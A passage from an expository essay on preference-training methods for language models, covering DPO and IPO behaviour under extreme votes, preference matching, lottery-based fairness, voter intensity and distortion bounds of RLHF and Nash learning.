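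They also reported that DPO drives an answer's probability to zero if the answer never wins a comparison, whereas IPO lowers it gradually. They consider this the more common problem, since a data set covering many possible answers will include some that appear only once and lose. The data set they printed for this experiment contains only two votes, one for A over B and one for B over A. The third answer doesn't appear, so neither DPO nor IPO could have changed its score, and the reported curves presumably come from data in which it lost at least once. The argument is still sound, because an answer that always loses has log-odds of minus infinity.

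These toy experiments show where training ends if it runs long enough, but developers usually stop much earlier. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B for two passes through sets of statements, after reversing between 0 and 50 per cent of the labels. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, accuracy held up under moderate noise when the model's internal representations clearly separated the two kinds of statement, and fell at lower noise levels when they did not. IPO's bounded push gave it no obvious advantage. But accuracy measures only whether the model favours the right answer, so a model could score well even if training had pushed it far too hard.

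### The four-answer example

Azar and colleagues' last example, which has four answers, matters because they report that DPO and IPO choose different winners and attribute the difference to the logit. The table gives the share of people who prefer each row's answer to each column's. The totals count an answer's comparison with itself as one half. The last two columns are recalculations, and the fitted scores are relative to answer 1.

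| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total | Average log-odds | Fitted Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | – | 99% | 25% | 25% | 1.99 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Answer 2 | 1% | – | 75% | 25% | 1.51 | −1.15 | −0.52 |
| Answer 3 | 75% | 25% | – | 25% | 1.75 | −0.27 | −0.26 |
| Answer 4 | 75% | 75% | 75% | – | 2.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Azar and colleagues report that with τ at 0.1, IPO picks answer 4, which beats every other answer, and DPO picks answer 1. They explain that answer 1's 99 per cent win over answer 2 heavily skews the result.

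The shares do not support that explanation. As an earlier section showed, fitted Bradley-Terry scores rank equally sampled answers by their totals. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) relies on the same theorem for models that predict events. Answer 4 has the highest total by a wide margin, and a fully trained DPO model that started with equal probabilities would give that answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Answer 4 also has the highest average log-odds.

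A 1963 result by Bühlmann and Huber explains why the 99 per cent win has so little effect on DPO. As Hamilton and colleagues recount, they showed that Bradley-Terry is the only model of its kind in which the number of wins for each item contains all the information about its strength. Suppose there is one vote for A over B, one for B over C and one for C over A. If all three votes are reversed, each item still has one win. If only the number of wins matters, the original and reversed votes must be equally likely, which requires the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A to multiply to 1, and this is the Bradley-Terry model's condition. A fitted model therefore counts a 99 per cent win as 0.99 of a win and gives no extra weight to near-unanimity.

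Something else must have produced the reported result. Stopping training early would not produce it, because ordinary gradient training raises answer 4 the most at the start, and answer 1 never overtakes it. Uneven sampling could produce it, but only if answers 1 and 2 were compared about 22 times as often as any other pair. A small sample is a more plausible cause. With a single vote on each pair, answer 1 would win all three of its comparisons about 6 per cent of the time, and DPO would then choose it at any penalty.

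The example therefore does not show that the logit and the identity transform disagree. Answer 1 would rank first by average log-odds only if it beat answer 2 with more than 99.6 per cent of the vote. Under fully fitted DPO, even a unanimous win would not put it first, because its total would rise only to 2.00. The objection about unanimous votes does not depend on this example, so it is unaffected.

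### When averages of shares and of log-odds disagree

The identity and logit transforms can favour different answers. Suppose A beats B with 52 per cent of the vote and beats C and D with 85 per cent each. B beats C with 99 per cent and D with 65 per cent, and C and D tie. If the developer samples the four answers equally often, A has an average share of 68 per cent and B has 65.5 per cent, so the identity transform favours A. But B's average log-odds are 1.28 and A's are 0.89, so the logit transform favours B, even though A beats every other answer head to head.

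B leads only because 99 per cent of people prefer it to C. If 90 per cent did, A would lead B on average log-odds by 0.89 to 0.68. Nine people in 100 changing their minds about B and C would therefore reverse the order of A and B, which is what Azar and colleagues feared.

Ordinary DPO would still rank A first, because A has the higher total. The next table gives the results when the model starts with four equally likely answers and τ is 0.1.

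| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| IPO (average shares) | 54% | 42% |
| DPO (fitted Bradley-Terry scores) | 78% | 22% |
| Logit transform (average log-odds) | 2% | 98% |

The methods can disagree because these votes violate the Bradley-Terry model. Under the model, if A is slightly better than B, A should beat C by more than B does, but in these votes it beats C by less. When votes fit the model, the average log-odds and the fitted scores give the same gaps, and the identity transform gives the same order. The measurement argument therefore supports averaging log-odds only where DPO would give the same answer. Where the two differ, the argument's assumption is false, so there is no basis for saying that the average log-odds measure value.

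### Extreme shares and unstable fits

Near-unanimous votes can also distort a model's predictions about pairs that nobody compared. By Xu and Kankanhalli's formula, a small error in one share can move another from 50 per cent to nearly 100, as an earlier section described. The two researchers proved that this problem affects the logit, the probit and any other model in which the share depends only on the gap in scores and rises smoothly with it, approaching 0 and 1 without reaching them. The curve is nearly flat at the ends, so a tiny change in a share there corresponds to a large change in the gap, which carries over to other pairs.

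They checked whether the effect appears in a trained language model by running DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In every data set, 99 per cent of the votes between the first and second animals favoured the first. The share favouring the second over the third varied between data sets, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5 points, and no vote compared the first with the third. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raising the share for the second animal over the third from 0 to 5 per cent should raise the share for the first over the third from 0 to 84 per cent.

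The trained models did swing from almost never choosing one animal to almost always choosing it after fairly small changes in the data, but not always where the theory predicted. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the model's existing biases and difficulties in training may explain the difference. The experiment confirms that extreme shares can make DPO unstable, but the formulas do not reliably predict when this will happen.

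They conclude that developers must either model dominant preferences accurately and accept this fragility, or weaken those preferences to make the model more robust. They think accuracy may matter more for a model that only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, while robustness may matter more for a general assistant.

### Replies to the objection

Developers who use the logit can limit the damage in several ways, and in RLHF this often happens without anyone planning it. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that reward models in practice tend to underfit unanimous votes, and that regularisation, an added penalty on extreme scores, is important in training them. Suppose the loss for a single pair includes 0.01 times the square of the score gap. A unanimous vote then produces a gap of 2.8, the same as a 94 per cent share without regularisation, and τ again controls the size of the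 push. The gap for a 51 per cent share falls only slightly, from 0.040 to 0.037. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, but stopping training early has a similar effect.

Another remedy is to smooth the labels. Im and Li list several variants of DPO designed for noisy votes, including cDPO, which treats each recorded vote as possibly mistaken. If the developer assumes a 5 per cent chance of error, a unanimous vote counts as a 95 per cent share and gives log-odds of 2.9. Smoothing lowers the log-odds for a 99 per cent share from 4.6 to 2.8, and for a 51 per cent share from 0.040 to 0.036.

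Smoothing works, but it weakens the original case for the logit. The log-odds of smoothed shares no longer equal the gaps in value, even if the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Smoothing also reduces the push, whereas the coin-flip model increases it, because careless votes in that model hide some of the agreement and the same share therefore implies a larger gap. Near unanimity, a smoothed logit behaves more like the identity transform. Its push at 99 per cent is 2.9 times its push at 75, compared with 4.2 for the plain logit and 2.0 for the identity. A developer who smooths labels is choosing stability near unanimity over an exact measure of value.

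Developers can also collect more information about each prompt. Xu and Kankanhalli proved that models of rankings of three or more answers are less sensitive than models of pairs, though rankings cost more to collect. With more raters per pair, a panel would less often be unanimous when the wider population is divided. If 80 per cent of people prefer A, a panel of three will agree unanimously on A 51 per cent of the time, a panel of ten 11 per cent, and a panel of twenty about 1 per cent. More raters don't help when people really are unanimous. An infinite push then favours the answer everyone wanted, but the penalty can no longer hold the model to its starting point on that pair.

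## The view that answers should mirror the division of opinion

The logit transform can also be defended without treating votes as measurements. If 51 per cent of people prefer answer A and the rest prefer B, a developer may want the model to give A 51 per cent of the time and B otherwise. The logit transform multiplies the reference model's odds of giving A by (p/(1 − p))^(1/τ), so it produces exactly that split when τ is 1 and the reference model gives A and B equally often. The identity transform with τ at 0.25 comes close for narrow majorities. It gives A 51.0 per cent of the time after a 51 to 49 vote and 59.9 per cent after a 60 to 40 vote, but only 88 per cent after a unanimous one.

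Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this goal *preference matching*. They argue that proportions matter because people increasingly use language models to make decisions. A restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for questions of opinion or taste, not for those with one correct answer.

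### Preference collapse

They call the opposite result, in which a model virtually ignores minority preferences, *preference collapse*. Suppose a reward model reproduces a 51 to 49 vote perfectly. It scores the majority's answer only 0.04 higher, but a language model that maximises its average score without a penalty will give that answer every time. Better data or a better reward model would not help, because the scores are already right.

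The usual penalty for departing from the reference model prevents complete collapse but introduces other distortions. When the penalty's weight, τ, is below 1, the model exaggerates majorities. Xiao and colleagues note that with τ at 0.1, the model gives an answer with more than 70 per cent support over 99 per cent of the time. By their formula, 61.3 per cent support is enough to produce this result.

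A lopsided reference model can also outweigh a narrow vote, as an earlier section showed, and such models seem to be common. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually put nearly all the probability on one answer in each pair, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect this is partly because the answers differ in length. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so it shrinks as the text grows. If every token had a probability of one half, an answer ten tokens longer than another would be about 1,000 times less likely.

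### Changing the penalty

Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus, R(π), that depends on how often the model gives an answer. Training then maximises the average of r + R(π), where r is the answer's score. With more than two answers, they aim to make each answer's probability proportional to e^r, which extends the Bradley-Terry model.

1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r + R(π) + πR′(π) is the same for every answer.
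2. On target, r equals log π plus a constant.
3. R(π) + πR′(π) must therefore equal −log π plus a constant. The left side is the derivative of πR(π), and integrating gives R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that do not affect the solution.

The average of −log π is the *entropy* of the model's answers, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly. The method therefore maximises average score plus entropy. This is the same as setting τ to 1 and using a reference model that assigns every possible text the same probability.

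That equivalence also explains why the plain method failed on real text. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so it can produce an enormous number of texts. Nearly all of them are meaningless, but the entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading probability over them. Xiao and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is high when a model gives low probability to the tokens it produces and usually indicates unnatural text. Perplexity was about 7 for OPT-1.3B with the ordinary penalty and 2,344 with the entropy bonus. One sample from Llama-2-7B repeated the word "thank" over and over.

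Their *conditional* version applies the entropy bonus only where the reference model's probability is above a threshold, and keeps the ordinary penalty elsewhere. In theory the model then matches preferences among the answers above the threshold. They trained both models on a public set of human preferences. For each test prompt they generated two answers and compared the language model's relative probabilities with the reward model's predicted preference. They measured the difference with the KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The table gives their results with τ at 1 and the threshold that worked best for each model.

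| Model | Penalty | Mismatch | Perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 |
| Llama-2-7B | Conditional matching | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 |
| OPT-1.3B | Ordinary | 1.17 | 6.64 | 89 |
| OPT-1.3B | Conditional matching | 0.89 | 6.78 | 241 |

The mismatch fell by 30 per cent for Llama and 24 per cent for OPT. Xiao and colleagues report a larger fall for OPT, 41 per cent, but with τ at 0.1, which multiplies the rewards by ten and so makes the target an exaggerated version of the vote. The answers also more than doubled in length, and their entropy fell, although the method is meant to encourage variety.

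In the experiments, changing the penalty helped, but neither model came close to mirroring the reward model's preferences. Both scored worse on average than log 2, or 0.69, which is what a model would score if it always gave the same answer to a question on which people divided evenly.

### Matching first choices

With three or more answers, mirroring opinion can also mean matching people's first choices. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach: if 30 per cent of people like an answer best, the model should give it about 30 per cent of the time. One rule that does this exactly is *random dictatorship*, which draws one person at random and gives that person's favourite answer.

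Kim and colleagues ask a training method to meet four axioms:

- *Monotonicity*: moving an answer up in someone's ranking never makes the model give it less often.
- *Pareto efficiency*: if everyone prefers A to B, the model gives A at least as often as B.
- *Population-proportional alignment*: each answer's probability is at least a fraction α of the share of people who like it best, where α is above zero and a value of 1 means an exact match.
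- *Population-bounded manipulability*: if the people who share a favourite misreport their preferences, the most they can gain depends on how many they are, and only a group that includes everyone can make its favourite certain.

Random dictatorship meets all four. Borda's rule and maximal lotteries fail the last two. But random dictatorship needs people's first choices, and developers usually have only pairwise votes, which do not reveal them. For example, every pair is tied if half of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair is also tied if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Nobody puts B first in the first case, but half do in the second.

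Pairwise votes set an upper limit on the share of people who like an answer best. Those people will vote for it in every comparison, so their share cannot exceed the lowest share of votes the answer gets against any alternative. Kim and colleagues make each answer's probability proportional to that lowest share. With two answers, the lowest shares are p and 1 − p, so a 51 to 49 vote produces answers in exactly that proportion, without a τ or a reference model.

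The next table applies both kinds of matching to the earlier example in which 41 people rank the answers A, B, C; 10 rank them A, C, B; and 49 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | People who rank it first | Matching Bradley-Terry scores | Matching worst shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | 30.8% | 46.4% |
| B | 49% | 52.5% | 44.5% |
| C | 0% | 16.6% | 9.1% |

Kim and colleagues' rule comes much closer to matching people's first choices here, but it still gives C about one time in eleven even though nobody ranks C first.

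The worst-share rule also limits how much people can gain by lying about their preferences. In an example from the same paper, 30 per cent of people rank the answers A, B, C; 45 per cent rank them B, A, C; and 25 per cent rank them C, A, B. A has the highest Borda score, so RLHF without a penalty always gives A. If the 45 per cent pretend to rank A last, it always gives B. Under the worst-share rule, the same lie raises B's frequency only from 36 to 45 per cent.

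A majoritarian will object that the rule doesn't always choose a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other in head-to-head comparisons. Kim and colleagues proved that no proportional rule can, because it would have to give all the probability to an answer that wins every comparison by 51 to 49, leaving none for the favourites of the other 49 per cent. They therefore added a setting that moves the model gradually from proportional answers towards the Condorcet winner.

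In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF's choices beat a randomly chosen film in 77.8 per cent of comparisons, but RLHF gave some people's favourites no chance of being chosen. The proportional rule's choices won only 59.9 per cent of comparisons, but the rule gave every film a probability at least 49 per cent as large as its share of first choices. The differences were much smaller when the language model Qwen2.5-3B was trained on general instructions, with GPT-4.1 standing in for human raters. For preferences about style, the worst-served group got 50 per cent of its proportional share under the proportional rule and 38 per cent under DPO. For preferences about the level of expertise, the figures were 14 and 13 per cent.

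Near-copies of an answer distort both kinds of matching too. Suppose people divide evenly between two views, and the model can word the first in ten equally good ways but the second in only one. Every pairwise vote is a tie, so matching either scores or worst shares gives all eleven texts the same probability, and the first view appears 91 per cent of the time. Random dictatorship would produce each view half the time. Kim and colleagues also proved that no method based on pairwise votes can guarantee an α above 2/M, where M is the number of answers. With 1,000 possible answers, an answer that half of people like best might be guaranteed only 0.1 per cent of the probability. A developer would have to group similar answers before matching.

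### The ethics of lotteries

The moral argument for proportional answers comes from philosophers who defend deciding by lot. Saunders's version, *lottery voting*, draws a single ballot to decide the outcome. Saunders (2011) notes in *Combining Lotteries and Voting* that this makes each side's chance of winning proportionate to its support. In a blog post, Saunders (2006) treats democracy as a question of distribution. If 60 per cent want one option and 40 per cent want another, majority rule gives the 60 per cent everything they want. Tossing a coin might be a fair division, but it would not be democratic because it would ignore the votes.

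Lottery voting also helps permanent minorities without anyone having to identify them. Amar (1984), discussing lotteries for choosing legislators, points out that courts rarely think of libertarians or socialists as minorities needing protection, though existing electoral rules deny them fair representation. Under a lottery, judges have less need to decide which groups deserve special treatment. A lottery likewise avoids a choice majoritarians would have to make, about which questions to exempt from the vote. But Amar also thinks majority rule is especially appealing where true pluralism prevails, so the case for a lottery is weaker if different people lose on different questions.

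A lottery gives fewer people the answer they want. When a share p prefers A, answering in proportion to opinion lowers the share of people satisfied by (1 − p)(2p − 1), compared with always giving A. The loss is about 1 percentage point at 51 per cent, rises to 12.5 points at 75 per cent, and falls back to about 1 point at 99 per cent. Mirroring opinion therefore satisfies only slightly fewer people when the vote is nearly tied, which is also when the losing side is largest.

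Philosophers have argued about a similar trade-off where lives are at stake. John Taurek asked whether a rescuer who can save either one person or five others must save the five. The rescuer could save the greater number, give both groups an equal chance, or hold a *weighted lottery*. A weighted lottery gives each group a chance in proportion to its size, so the five would have a five in six chance. Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, says weighted lotteries have perhaps had the least support of the three.

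Thomas Scanlon, a critic of weighted lotteries, holds that each person's claim already counts when the extra people in the larger group decide the outcome, so a lottery adds nothing. Saunders replies that the objections of Scanlon and Iwao Hirose do not show weighted lotteries to be unfair, and offers a new argument for them based on fairness and Pareto optimality. The dispute remains open, but a lottery is easier to defend for a model that answers the same question many times than for a rescuer who chooses once.

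### A comparison with votes and seats

Political scientists use a similar formula to describe how a party's votes turn into seats in a legislature:

seat odds = bias × (vote odds)^exponent.

King and Browning (1987), in *Democratic Representation and Partisan Bias in Congressional Elections*, built a general model of the relationship between votes and seats to separate two ideas that earlier work had often confused. The first is partisan bias, an advantage for one party at the same share of the vote. The second is how strongly seats respond to votes, which the model represents with an exponent. An exponent of 1 without bias is proportional representation. An exponent of 3 is the *cube law*, an old rule of thumb for elections in single-member districts.

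In the training formula the exponent is 1/τ, and the reference model's odds take the place of the bias. The table assumes no bias.

| Exponent | τ | 51% of votes | 55% of votes | 60% of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (proportional) | 1 | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 3 (cube law) | 1/3 | 53.0% | 64.6% | 77.1% |
| 10 (a common DPO setting) | 0.1 | 59.9% | 88.1% | 98.3% |

*The Relationship between Seats and Votes in Two Party Systems* (1973) found that in twelve US congressional elections, a party gained about 1.9 points in seats for each 1-point gain in votes. The exponent of this curve equals its slope at an even vote, so the finding corresponds to an exponent of roughly 1.9, or a τ of 0.53. DPO with τ at 0.1 is about five times as responsive to a close vote.

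The bias can be much larger. The Qwen2.5-7B model in an earlier example split its probability between two answers 95.6 to 4.4. If people were evenly divided between those answers, a model trained from it with τ at 1 would keep exactly that 95.6 to 4.4 split.

The comparison applies only to the formulas. In elections, large parties win extra seats because of how voters are spread across districts, whereas an engineer chooses τ. Members of a legislature also meet and bargain, but a model's answers go separately to different users.

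### Why Nash learning cannot match preferences

Without a penalty, Nash learning always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one, however narrow its majorities, so it does not mirror opinion. Shi and colleagues proved that no smooth transform of the preference shares can make the target proportions the game's only solution for every target.

1. If votes fit the Bradley-Terry model, the share preferring answer i to answer j depends only on the ratio π(i)/π(j). The payoff for i against j is therefore a function f of that ratio, and a tie pays a constant C.
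2. If the target is the only solution, its average payoff must be the same whichever answer the opponent gives.
3. This has to hold for every target. Moving a little probability between two answers, and comparing the effect against two different opposing answers, shows that x × f(x) must have a constant slope. So f(x) = a/x + b for some constants a and b.
4. The average payoff against answer j is then b + [C + (n − 1)a − b] × π(j). It is the same for every j only if b = C + (n − 1)a.

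The payoff must therefore depend on n, which is enormous and unknown for a language model. The only way to avoid this is to set a to zero, but then every contest has the same payoff and any policy is a solution.

With two possible answers, a payoff that does work gives the first policy 1 when both policies give the same answer, and −(1 − p)/p when it gives an answer that a share p of people prefer to the opponent's. After a 51 to 49 vote for A, a policy that gives A 51 per cent of the time then has an average payoff of zero whichever answer its opponent gives. But this game rewards a policy for matching its opponent's answer, which has little to do with whether the answer is good.

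Shi and colleagues leave games with a penalty for future work, and the theorem does not rule out matching in them. If votes fit the Bradley-Terry model and the payoff is the log-odds, the payoff is r(y) − r(y′), so the opponent's score does not affect which answers a policy should give. With τ at 1 and an even reference model, the solution is then the same as in RLHF and matches preferences exactly. It also faces the same obstacle as RLHF, because no real reference model is even.

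### Objections and replies

A user who asks a question once gets one answer and cannot see how opinion divides. The restaurant chain would get either "vegan" or "meat", and to learn how its customers split it would have to ask many times or ask for the split directly. A model can report that 51 per cent prefer A, or present both sides in one answer, without choosing its answers at random. Xiao and colleagues' argument from better decisions therefore supports telling users about disagreement more than it supports random answers. Random answers do have a benefit across many users, since a model that always took the majority's side might spread that view more widely than its support justified.

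Another natural objection is that chance is no reason for anything. A user who is told B instead of A can fairly ask why, and the only explanation is the result of the draw. Saunders (2008) replies to this objection in *The equality of lotteries*, which defends a lottery for school places in the English city of Brighton and Hove. Saunders argues that when people have equal claims to something they cannot all have, there is no reason to favour one of them, so a lottery recognises their equal claims by giving them equal chances. It also keeps unjust influences out of the decision.

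This reply works for school places because the people in the draw are the ones who want the places. In preference training, the draw is in effect among raters, but someone else receives the answer. A user has no obvious reason to accept an answer they dislike just to give a stranger's vote its proper weight. The reply is more convincing if the raters are a fair sample of users and the claim at stake is that a group should have its view heard.

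Some minority answers are harmful. If 1 per cent of raters prefer dangerous medical advice and a million people ask the question, a model that matched preferences exactly would give that advice about 10,000 times. A model that followed the majority would never give it, but would always give bad advice that most raters liked. A developer could remove unacceptable answers first and match preferences among the rest. Xiao and colleagues' theorem allows this, because it holds for any set of permitted answers. Their experiments, however, used the reference model's probabilities to define the set, which filters out unusual text rather than harmful text. Someone would still have to decide which answers are unacceptable, and making that decision by lottery would not be fair if the draw included the people who prefer the harmful answers.

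## The view that vote shares cannot stand in for intensity

A lottery gives the 49 people on the losing side of a close vote some of the answers they want. But like the step, identity and logit transforms, it treats someone who barely prefers an answer the same as someone who badly needs it. Critics argue that a developer who wants to serve people well must also know how much they care, and that no transform can recover this from the preference share.

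### A mild majority and an intense minority

The political scientist Robert Dahl set out the problem in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), mainly in chapter 4. *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) quotes a passage in which Dahl imagines a bare majority that only slightly prefers x and a bare minority that very strongly prefers y. Dahl thought even people who usually accept majority rule might find it intolerable in this case, and that probably no one would defend it in every situation.

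In an example from Kendall and Carey, two couples have finished dinner and must choose between playing bridge, going to the cinema, listening to chamber music, and sitting and chatting. Three of them have only a mild preference. The fourth, Mr Smith, is exhausted, has listened to chamber music all afternoon and wants only to chat. Some theorists would say that Mr Smith should get his way, because the others would give up little and avoid a quarrel.

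Kendall and Carey reject the view that intense preferences should win just because they are intense. They worry more that a political system will be unstable and defeat its own aims if it fails to win people's cooperation. This concern applies only weakly to a language model, since users who dislike its answers can stop using it without disrupting anything. The case for counting intensity in preference training therefore has to rest mainly on how well the answers serve people. In the earlier chatbot example, the students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant are an intense minority with this kind of claim.

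Kendall and Carey quote Henry Mayo, who conceded in 1960 that it seems absurd for a lukewarm majority to overrule passionate dissenters, but thought this would rarely happen except to permanent minorities. According to the old student notes in Wikisum's *Dahl*, Dahl concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve this problem, and that minorities in the United States owe their protection to widely shared values.

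Respecting intensity can also mean overruling majorities. Nitzan and Nitzan (2023), in *Balancing Democracy*, compared voting rules by how much each is expected to erode the principle it violates, either majority rule or respect for intensity. The expected erosion was smaller under majority rule than under Borda's rule, and plurality voting had the smallest of the three.

### Objections to comparing intensities

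*Intensity comparisons, the Borda rule and democratic theory* (Lagerspetz, 2013) distinguishes three objections to counting the intensity of preferences. Some theorists, following the economist Lionel Robbins, hold that comparing the strength of two people's preferences is meaningless, because we can observe choices but not intensities. Others think that intensity should not count even if we could measure it. Schwartz, for example, wrote in 1986 that favouring intense preferences means favouring people who are "bigoted, greedy, meddlesome". A third group thinks that no method could collect information about intensity from a whole electorate and still leave voters with equal power.

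Dahl also doubted that judgments of intensity could be justified. *A Postscript to Professor Dahl's “Preface”* (Morgan 1957) called these doubts peculiar. People do make such judgments. Lagerspetz notes that we can give reasons for spending a million on health care for poor children rather than on tax cuts for the wealthy, and that welfare agencies make such comparisons. But these judgments rely on evidence and imagination rather than votes.

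*A welfarist critique of social choice theory* (Lehtinen, 2015) defends a more limited use of comparisons. A theorist can assume a set of intensities and test every voting rule against it. The theorist doesn't have to measure real people's feelings, and the assumption favours no rule in advance. The numerical examples below use this method.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey have an answer to Schwartz's complaint in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). They argue that a person's power over a decision should be proportional to their *stake* in it, meaning how much the decision affects their interests, and that strong feelings alone do not create a stake. A meddlesome person may care a great deal about what a stranger reads but has little at stake.

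They also prove that weighting votes by stakes produces the best result for society by a given standard, which in the simplest case is the sum of everyone's interests.

1. Let I(A) and I(B) measure how well A and B serve a person's interests, and give that person a vote with weight |I(A) − I(B)|.
2. Each supporter of A then adds I(A) − I(B) to A's lead, and each supporter of B subtracts I(B) − I(A), which is the same as adding I(A) − I(B).
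3. A's lead is therefore the sum of I(A) − I(B) over everyone, so A wins exactly when it serves people's interests better in total.

The same argument works if the standard gives extra weight to people who are worse off. The rule also prevents voting cycles, because every answer has a total and totals can always be ranked. But the weights differ for every pair of answers, so anyone applying the rule must already know the intensities that votes leave out. A developer might estimate some stakes from facts, such as which students qualify for a Pell Grant, without asking anyone how strongly they feel.

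Asking people how strongly they prefer an answer gives them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose users rate two answers from 0 to 10 and the answer with the higher total wins. Anyone who wants to influence the result should give their favourite 10 and the other answer 0. If everybody does this, the totals only show how many people prefer each answer, just as a majority vote would.

Lehtinen agrees that voting by ratings is highly manipulable, but defends strategic voting in general. In Lehtinen's models, voters who give up on their favourite and support a more widely liked candidate reveal something about how strong their preferences are, and the candidate with the highest total utility wins more often than when everyone votes sincerely. This defence needs at least three options, because with only two answers, voting against your favourite cannot help you, so no strategic vote can express how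 much you care.

### Two populations with the same vote share

Even if everyone votes sincerely and the developer has unlimited votes, the vote share can fail to show which answer is better on average. A person's *value gap* is how much more they value answer A than answer B. The next table compares two populations in which each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry model, so that someone with gap g votes for A with probability σ(g).

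| | Everyone mildly prefers A | Mild majority, intense minority |
|---|---|---|
| Value gaps | 0.405 for everyone | 0.847 for 85.7% of people, −10 for 14.3% |
| Chance of voting for A | 60% | 70% in the majority, almost 0 in the minority |
| Share of votes for A | 60% | 60% |
| Average gap | 0.405 | −0.70 |

In the second population, A's vote share is 0.857 × 0.70, or 60 per cent, because the minority adds almost nothing. The average gap is 0.857 × 0.847 − 0.143 × 10, or about −0.70. A is therefore better on average in the first population and B is better in the second, although the vote shares are the same.

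A transform's output depends only on the vote share, so it must be the same in both cases. The step, identity and logit transforms all favour A at 60 per cent, and a transform that favoured B at that share would be wrong about the first population.

Narrow majorities are the least informative. If nobody's gap is larger than 10 in either direction, a 51 per cent share is compatible with any average gap from about −3.1 to 3.4. The average is lowest when 55 per cent of people prefer A by 2.4 and 45 per cent prefer B by 10. We can be sure that A is better on average only when its share exceeds about 74 per cent. That threshold falls to about 63 per cent if gaps can be no larger than 5, and to about 53 per cent if they can be no larger than 2.

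These are extreme cases. If a developer has no reason to think either side cares more, the majority's answer is still the better guess. But after a 51 to 49 vote, that guess can be wrong even if the minority cares only slightly more.

### When the share would be enough

The identity transform would recover the average gap if people's choices followed a straight line. Suppose a person's chance of voting for A is ½ + k × gap, for some constant k small enough to keep every chance between 0 and 1. Averaging over everyone gives

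p = ½ + k × average gap.

The identity push, (p − ½)/τ, then equals k/τ times the average gap, however intensities vary. If k is 0.05, A would get 52.0 per cent of the votes in the first population and 46.5 per cent in the second, so the push would have the correct sign in both.

As an earlier section mentioned, Halpern and colleagues showed that shares identify the better answer reliably only under a linear rule of this kind. For the rule to cover gaps as large as 10, a person with a gap of 1 would have to choose their preferred answer only 55 per cent of the time, and people are much more consistent than that on easy comparisons. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of two answers that differ only in an obvious spelling mistake. Nearly everyone will choose the correct spelling, just as nearly everyone will choose accurate medical advice over dangerous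 advice, though the second choice matters far more.

### Distortion

Voting theorists use *distortion* to measure how much welfare a voting rule can lose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) apply this measure to preference training in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They divide the highest average utility that any permitted model could give people by the average utility the trained model gives them, and take the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always does as well as possible, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case it delivers half the average utility it could.

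Their bounds depend on several assumptions. Each person assigns every answer a utility u between 0 and 1. A person who compares answers x and y chooses x with probability σ(η × (u(x) − u(y))), where η measures how consistently people choose. (Gölz and colleagues call this number β, but it is unrelated to the penalty.) The developer has unlimited votes on a single prompt and draws the answers in each comparison independently from a fixed distribution. The trained model can use any probabilities within a set KL distance of the reference model.

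The second population in the table above fits these assumptions with η = 10. The majority values A at 0.085 and B at 0, and the minority values B at 1 and A at 0. Always giving A yields an average utility of 0.073, while always giving B yields 0.143. Following the majority therefore yields about half the highest possible average utility.

Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning, which looks for the model that does best against its toughest opponent, has a distortion of exactly

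(η/4)/(σ(η) − ½),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. The proof that it is never higher takes three steps.

1. The Nash model wins on average at least half the votes against any other permitted model, including the one with the highest average utility.
2. The curve σ is steepest at zero, where its slope is ¼, and flattens as the gap grows. It follows that the Nash model's average share of the vote against the best model, minus one half, is at most (η/4) × U(Nash) − (σ(η) − ½) × U(best), where U is average utility.
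3. By the first step this quantity cannot be negative, so U(best)/U(Nash) is at most (η/4)/(σ(η) − ½).

No other method can guarantee less distortion if each person votes only once. To see why, suppose η is 5, 20 per cent of people value A at 1 and every other answer at 0, and the remaining 80 per cent value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A's average utility is then 0.20, and that of every other answer is 0.08. People in the minority nearly always vote for A, while those in the majority vote against it 62 per cent of the time, so every contest is a tie. A method can therefore only guess which answer is A, and with many answers it will usually pick one whose average utility is about 2.5 times lower.

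RLHF and DPO have the same distortion in this setting. Without a limit on KL distance, both produce the answer with the highest Borda score. The proof has to use the bound in step 2 twice, so the upper limit on their distortion is the square of the figure for Nash learning. Gölz and colleagues also proved that, for large η, their distortion is at least about η, twice that of Nash learning. IPO without a penalty produces the same answer, so these bounds apply to it as well.

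| η | Chance of choosing the better answer when the gap is 1 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF and DPO, no KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

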